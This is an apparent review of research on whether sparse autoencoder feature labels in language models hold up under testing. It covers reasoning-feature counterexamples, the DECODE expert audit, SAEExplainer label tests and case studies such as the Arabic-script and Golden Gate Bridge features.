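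Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak. Enkhbayar also calls features with strongly negative statistics misleading, although the method should produce some negative values by chance alone. Most importantly for labels, the test only checks whether a feature's activation is related to sentiment, so a feature could pass with a completely wrong label.

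False discovery control can't fix a biased test either. The label "catamarans" does far better than chance on feature A's top activations, so it would pass however many features the researcher tests. Requiring a high score on held-out passages is stricter than requiring a score better than chance. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) labeled 11,082 features by showing a language model active and inactive passages, then asked a second model to use each label to identify the active ones among new passages. Only 1,772 labels, or 16%, reached a Matthews correlation of 0.7, which corresponds to 85% accuracy if the two groups of passages are equal in size and have the same error rate.

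A correct label for what activates a feature also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features related to Gemma 2 9B's answers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They chose this example after seeing the results, but across four models, predictions based on how activations vary with the output got the direction of a removal's effect right only 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in activation, were right 91% to 97% of the time.

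## How often do published feature interpretations survive these checks?

The share of interpretations that survive varies because researchers choose different features and test them with different degrees of rigor. A label for a simple concept can do well on ordinary text, but a label for an abstract one may fail as soon as someone searches for counterexamples.

Four sources show how much the results vary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had experts assess the labels for a whole SAE. *SAEExplainer* tests Neuronpedia's labels on samples of 300 features. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) assessed only neurons whose labels already had very high scores. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests features that seem to detect reasoning.

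| Source | Units | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | All 16,384 features of one SAE | Do the labels fit passages from the whole activation range? | 45% to 51% well explained |
| *SAEExplainer* | 300 features in each of six layers | Do texts written from the label activate the feature more than neutral texts? | 38% to 70% passed |
| Huang and colleagues | 300 neurons with high-scoring labels | Does the label cover the right words? | Precision 64%, recall 50% |
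| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* | 248 candidate reasoning features | Can a language model find counterexamples? | None passed |

Averaging these results would make no sense, because the reasoning features were given the hardest test and reasoning is harder to define than most concepts.

### Do "reasoning features" detect reasoning?

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning. They usually compare each feature's activations on written-out reasoning and on other text, then pick the features with the largest difference. But written-out reasoning also uses different words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that only detects those words would be picked too.

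*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines this problem in 22 setups, which differ in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the way of ranking features. The 14 main setups use two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The reasoning text came either from solutions to hard math problems or from answers to general questions, and the other text came from the Pile. The researchers cut everything into 64-token passages and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

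$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The 100 features with the highest $d$ in each setup became the candidates.

The two kinds of reasoning text mostly led to different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from the math solutions were also candidates from the general questions. A general reasoning feature should appear in both lists, so the ranking probably depends a good deal on the text's subject and style.

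### Inserting words into ordinary text

The researchers then checked whether a few words were enough to activate each candidate. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text, and inserted some of them into passages from the Pile. There were eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start of the passage or using them to replace random words. For each way, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and classified the feature by the largest $d$. The table adds up the 14 main setups, so a feature that was a candidate in two of them counts twice:

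| Effect of inserted words | Cohen's $d$ | Candidates (of 1,400) | Range across setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 23% to 66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6% to 16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14% to 25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 364 (26%) | 10% to 55% |

The paper's headline result is that inserted words activated 45% to 90% of candidates, but this range includes small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that an altered passage activates the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time. For a $d$ of 0.8, it would be 71%. In the other eight setups, the range was 43% to 96%. In one of them, with Gemma 2 2B and the general questions, 43 candidates responded to inserted words, but 35 of the effects were small and only one was large.

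Taking the best of eight attempts let in few features by luck because the samples were large. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that doesn't respond to the words would reach a $d$ of 0.2 less than 0.1% of the time in a single attempt, so fewer than 1% of such features would pass in eight attempts.

A feature that responds to inserted words may still track reasoning. "Wait" often signals that a writer is about to reconsider, so a feature for reconsidering could sensibly respond to it. However, the inserted words had about as much effect as real reasoning. The average $d$ for inserted words ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across the main setups, compared with 0.68 to 1.04 between reasoning and other text.

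In one setup with Gemma 3 12B, inserted words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 for real reasoning text. The match was less close for a typical feature, as the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for real reasoning text.

### Searching for counterexamples

Features that barely responded to inserted words might still detect something other than reasoning. The researchers took up to 20 of these features from each setup, for a total of 248 across the main setups, and had Gemini 3 Pro try to show that they don't represent reasoning.

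Gemini read passages that strongly activated the feature and guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote passages that fit the guess but contain no reasoning. Each counted as a counterexample if it raised the activation above half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning text. Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted as a counterexample if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. It wrote five passages of each kind per round until it had three counterexamples of each kind or had completed ten rounds. Finally, it judged whether the feature represents reasoning.

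It answered no for all 248 features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features it judged in the other setups.

One rejected feature, in Gemma 3 4B, activated strongly on first-person accounts of solving a problem. It also activated strongly on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply," but was inactive on a plain solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. The feature seems to respond to a style of writing, with words such as "effectively" and "first", rather than to reasoning.

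### What does "none of 248" mean?

A genuine reasoning feature is defined as one that responds to reasoning, ignores other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when someone paraphrases the reasoning. This definition is strict, and a fairly good feature could fail to meet it. A feature that missed just 10% of paraphrases would have an 89% chance of missing at least three in 50 attempts.

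But most of the features failed much faster. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed at most two rounds, or ten paraphrases. A feature that misses 10% of paraphrases would have only a 7% chance of missing at least three in ten. Gemini was looking for weak points, so its success rate overstates how often these features would fail on ordinary text, but the counterexamples were clearly not hard to find.

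Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One passage that supposedly contains no reasoning is about working out whether a car's tires need air, which many people would call practical reasoning. Another original passage is a plan for thinking through the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase only states that biased data causes ethical risks. The paraphrase loses the planning as well as the wording, so a feature for planning should stay inactive on it. Gemini also generated the guesses, the passages and the verdicts, so an error in how it classifies reasoning could affect every step.

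The result also applies only to individual features that researchers selected by comparing reasoning with other text. The paper acknowledges that a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a typical phrase and the reasoning behind it. Other kinds of SAE might do better. For example, Wang and colleagues found a backtracking feature in an SAE trained on averaged activations, and it usually stayed active without words such as "wait".

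### Why an SAE might prefer the typical phrase

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why an SAE could pick up typical phrases more easily than reasoning. Suppose the model's activation on a reasoning passage is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as "wait", that appears in every reasoning passage. The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning. It varies randomly from passage to passage, is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and has a typical length of 1.

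If an SAE already has a feature for each of these $k$ directions and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best choice is to move every activation towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and set any that are smaller than this to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda/2 = 0.2$, the cue starts with the same squared length as the other 100 activations combined. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The other activations are typically about 0.1 each, so most of them become zero, and together they keep about 1% of their squared length.

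This model explains how an SAE could favor cues, but it assumes that reasoning passages share only the cue. If the language model also had a fixed direction for reasoning itself, that direction would survive the penalty as easily as the cue does. The argument therefore can't show that such a direction is missing or that an SAE would fail to find it.

A small steering experiment didn't support the reasoning labels either. When the researchers amplified each of the top three candidates in one setup, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 38% to 33% for one, 20% for another and 14% for the third. But amplifying a feature can damage a model's output whatever the feature represents, and the researchers don't consider steering a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

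### High-scoring labels from 2023

The reasoning labels came from comparing two kinds of text. An earlier test examined labels that GPT-4 had written from top activations, for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI had put the number of such neurons at a little over 1,000.)

To check whether each label was too broad, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To check whether it was too narrow, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

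On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the tokens that activated the neuron. One neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" but not on "2003". The labels were still much better than chance, since the F1 score fell from 0.56 to zero when the researchers paired neurons with labels at random.

Labels with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 score was −0.1, although the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which would weaken any correlation. Huang and colleagues point out that the simulation test uses only a few random passages, which rarely contain the words that a broad label wrongly covers.

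These error rates depend on which activations count and how broadly vague labels are interpreted. The test counted any activation above zero, so a label that fits only the strong activations would have lower recall. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the vague phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. Suppose a group of neurons represents years. If we replace their activations on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with those they would have for the year 2000, the model should output 2001. They ran tests like this with tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well their labels matched the concept and replaced the activations of the highest-ranked ones.

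In most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as replacing the activations of random neurons. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but choosing them by measuring their activations directly worked better still. Changing a single neuron did not have the expected effect in any task. A label can be right about what activates a neuron even if the neuron has little influence by itself, so these failures don't add to the error rates above, but they do mean that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

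These figures are most useful as a historical record because GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, neurons tend to be more polysemantic than SAE features, and explainers have improved a good deal since 2023.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues set out to assess a whole SAE with DECODE, a visual tool for finding bad labels. Three interpretability researchers used it on an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The tool gave them passages from four levels of activation, labels from three explainers, and each label's scores. Each expert spent about two hours sorting the features into five categories. The numbers in parentheses are the features that the expert classified by hand:

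| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the passages | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no clear pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in spelling or word form | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
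| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

All three experts ended up with about half of the features well explained and most of the others noisy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because each expert classified only about 100 features (0.6%) by hand. Automatic rules and a classifier trained on that expert's choices labeled the rest.

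The tool's default settings also make a result near half more likely. It automatically marks features with low average scores as needing revision, and Kim and colleagues set the default cut-off so that this group and the well-explained group are roughly equal in size. The experts could change the cut-off and could later move a feature to the well-explained group.

The smaller categories are even less certain. One expert's results include 17 times as many features with missed syntax as another's, but these totals are extrapolated from six features in one case and three in the other.

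To check the classifications, one of the paper's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. Measured against this review, the average F1 score across the five categories was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the experts' choices and between 0.23 and 0.29 for the classifier's. The tool deliberately gives experts ambiguous features, so the classifier may do better on the rest. The reference answers are also mostly one person's judgment.

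When two experts classified the same feature, their agreement was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained and not noisy.

Automatic scores alone would have given a more favorable picture. Using only the default cut-offs, Kim and colleagues classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The results from the experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

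Comparing features side by side also revealed that one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature. This looks like the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. The label for the "state" feature was accurate, but a researcher reading it alone wouldn't learn that the "sta" feature missed that word.

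### Writing text from the label

In DECODE, people compare labels with passages. A more direct check is to write new text based on the label and see whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* runs two versions of this test on Neuronpedia's labels for features in two layers of each of three models.

In the strict version, a language model writes ten sentences from each label. A sentence passes if it raises the feature's activation above half of the maximum stored on Neuronpedia. In the lenient version, the model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passes if the first group has a higher average activation. The table compares Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, with labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote:

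| Model and layer | Strict, default | Strict, Claude | Lenient, default | Lenient, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 56% | 49% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38% | 44% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 38% | 42% |

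The strict results are low partly because many ordinary passages that activate a feature would not reach half of the maximum. The lenient results are more worrying, since a label passes if text generated from it activates the feature even slightly more than neutral text does. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, more than 60% of the default labels failed this lenient test.

Better explainers fix many of these failures, so the problem is often the explainer rather than the feature. For layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, 86% of Claude's labels passed the lenient test, yet Kim and colleagues' experts classified nearly half the features as noisy in an SAE of the same size, probably the same one. Both results could be right if many features have a describable pattern in their strong activations and no clear pattern in their weak ones. The experts looked at passages from every activation level, while a label can pass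 the lenient test by producing strong activations alone.

One feature in Gemma 2 9B shows how a plausible label can fail. The feature responds to Dart, a programming language, but Neuronpedia described it as responding to "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about adding a button to a web page didn't activate it at all.

GPT-5 labeled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to present-tense verbs that end in "-s". A sentence with several such verbs did not activate it at all, but a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it strongly.

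The feature's activation on those titles was 12.4, four times the highest value stored on Neuronpedia. The label was therefore based on passages that activate the feature far less strongly than other text can, probably because the corpus contained few titles of this kind. A low stored maximum also makes the strict test easier to pass.

*SAEExplainer* proposes training an explainer to write labels whose texts produce high activations. The explainer's labels scored between 27% and 58% on the strict test and did better than Claude's in all six layers. But this kind of training rewards a label for naming the strongest trigger and ignoring the rest. For the invented feature that is mostly active on "boat", the label "catamarans" would score very well. The paper's experiments suggest a similar trade-off between high activations and a broad description of the feature's meaning.

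### Labels that fail on a different kind of text

A label can also be accurate on one kind of text and wrong on another, as with BERT's neuron 221. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which researchers used chat-format conversations to identify a feature for refusal, when a model declines to answer a request. According to the paper, the feature did not generalize to web text.

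Lee and colleagues use an invented translation model to explain how this can happen. In its training text, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on these people could represent either "doctor" or "male", and researchers could find out which by testing it on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, but not on more text of the same kind. The refusal feature may have had a similar problem if refusals in the chat data always occurred with something else, such as the chat format.

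### Features that held up

Some interpretations have survived serious tests. Anthropic's researchers tested the Arabic-script feature from their 2023 dictionary across its full range of activations. The label fit nearly all of the strong activations but only a quarter of the weakest.

The feature misses some Arabic text, so a complete label would need some exceptions. Over about 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74. In a random sample of Arabic text, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature for Arabic was active on all five. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature is usually active only on the second.

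The feature also affects the model's output as its label suggests. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, both where the feature was strongly active and where its activation was about half as high.

This success is weak evidence of how often other labels would survive. The researchers chose the feature because a program can recognize Arabic script. They note that a similar program would be hard to write for most features, such as one that responds to text about fantasy games.

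Templeton and colleagues tested more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well each feature's label matched the text. The four features respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. A rating of 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the text, 1 meant it was only vaguely related or applied elsewhere in the passage, 2 meant it was loosely related to the active token or applied near it, and 3 meant it clearly described the active token.

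The ratings were high for strong activations and fell for weaker ones, but some weak activations were still recognizably related to the label. For example, the transport feature, which activates strongly on tunnels and bridges, activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward. They also rated a random sample of features and found that the text fit the features' labels much better than it fit the labels of neurons in the preceding layer. This result favors SAE features over neurons, but it doesn't mean most of the features' labels are correct.

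The ratings only test whether a label fits when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate when it should, because unbiased samples of text about a concept are difficult to produce. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence they show, so it must detect more than the English words "Golden Gate".

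Templeton and colleagues also tried to disprove some of their own labels. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, which fit several possible labels. It was active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it isn't specific to Python. It was inactive on misspellings in ordinary English, so it doesn't detect typing errors in general. It was also active on code that divides by zero, which contains no misspelling. They concluded that the feature represents a wide variety of errors in code.

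Another feature was active on the name of a function that adds two numbers. When Templeton and colleagues changed the function to multiply them instead, the feature was inactive on the same name. It was active again when the function didn't add the numbers itself but called another function that did. No lookup table based on single tokens could reproduce this, because the name was the same each time. These are strong tests of what the two features respond to, but the paper gives only a few examples for each and no error rate. The code-error feature is also active on much that isn't an error, as noted in the online critique of the paper.
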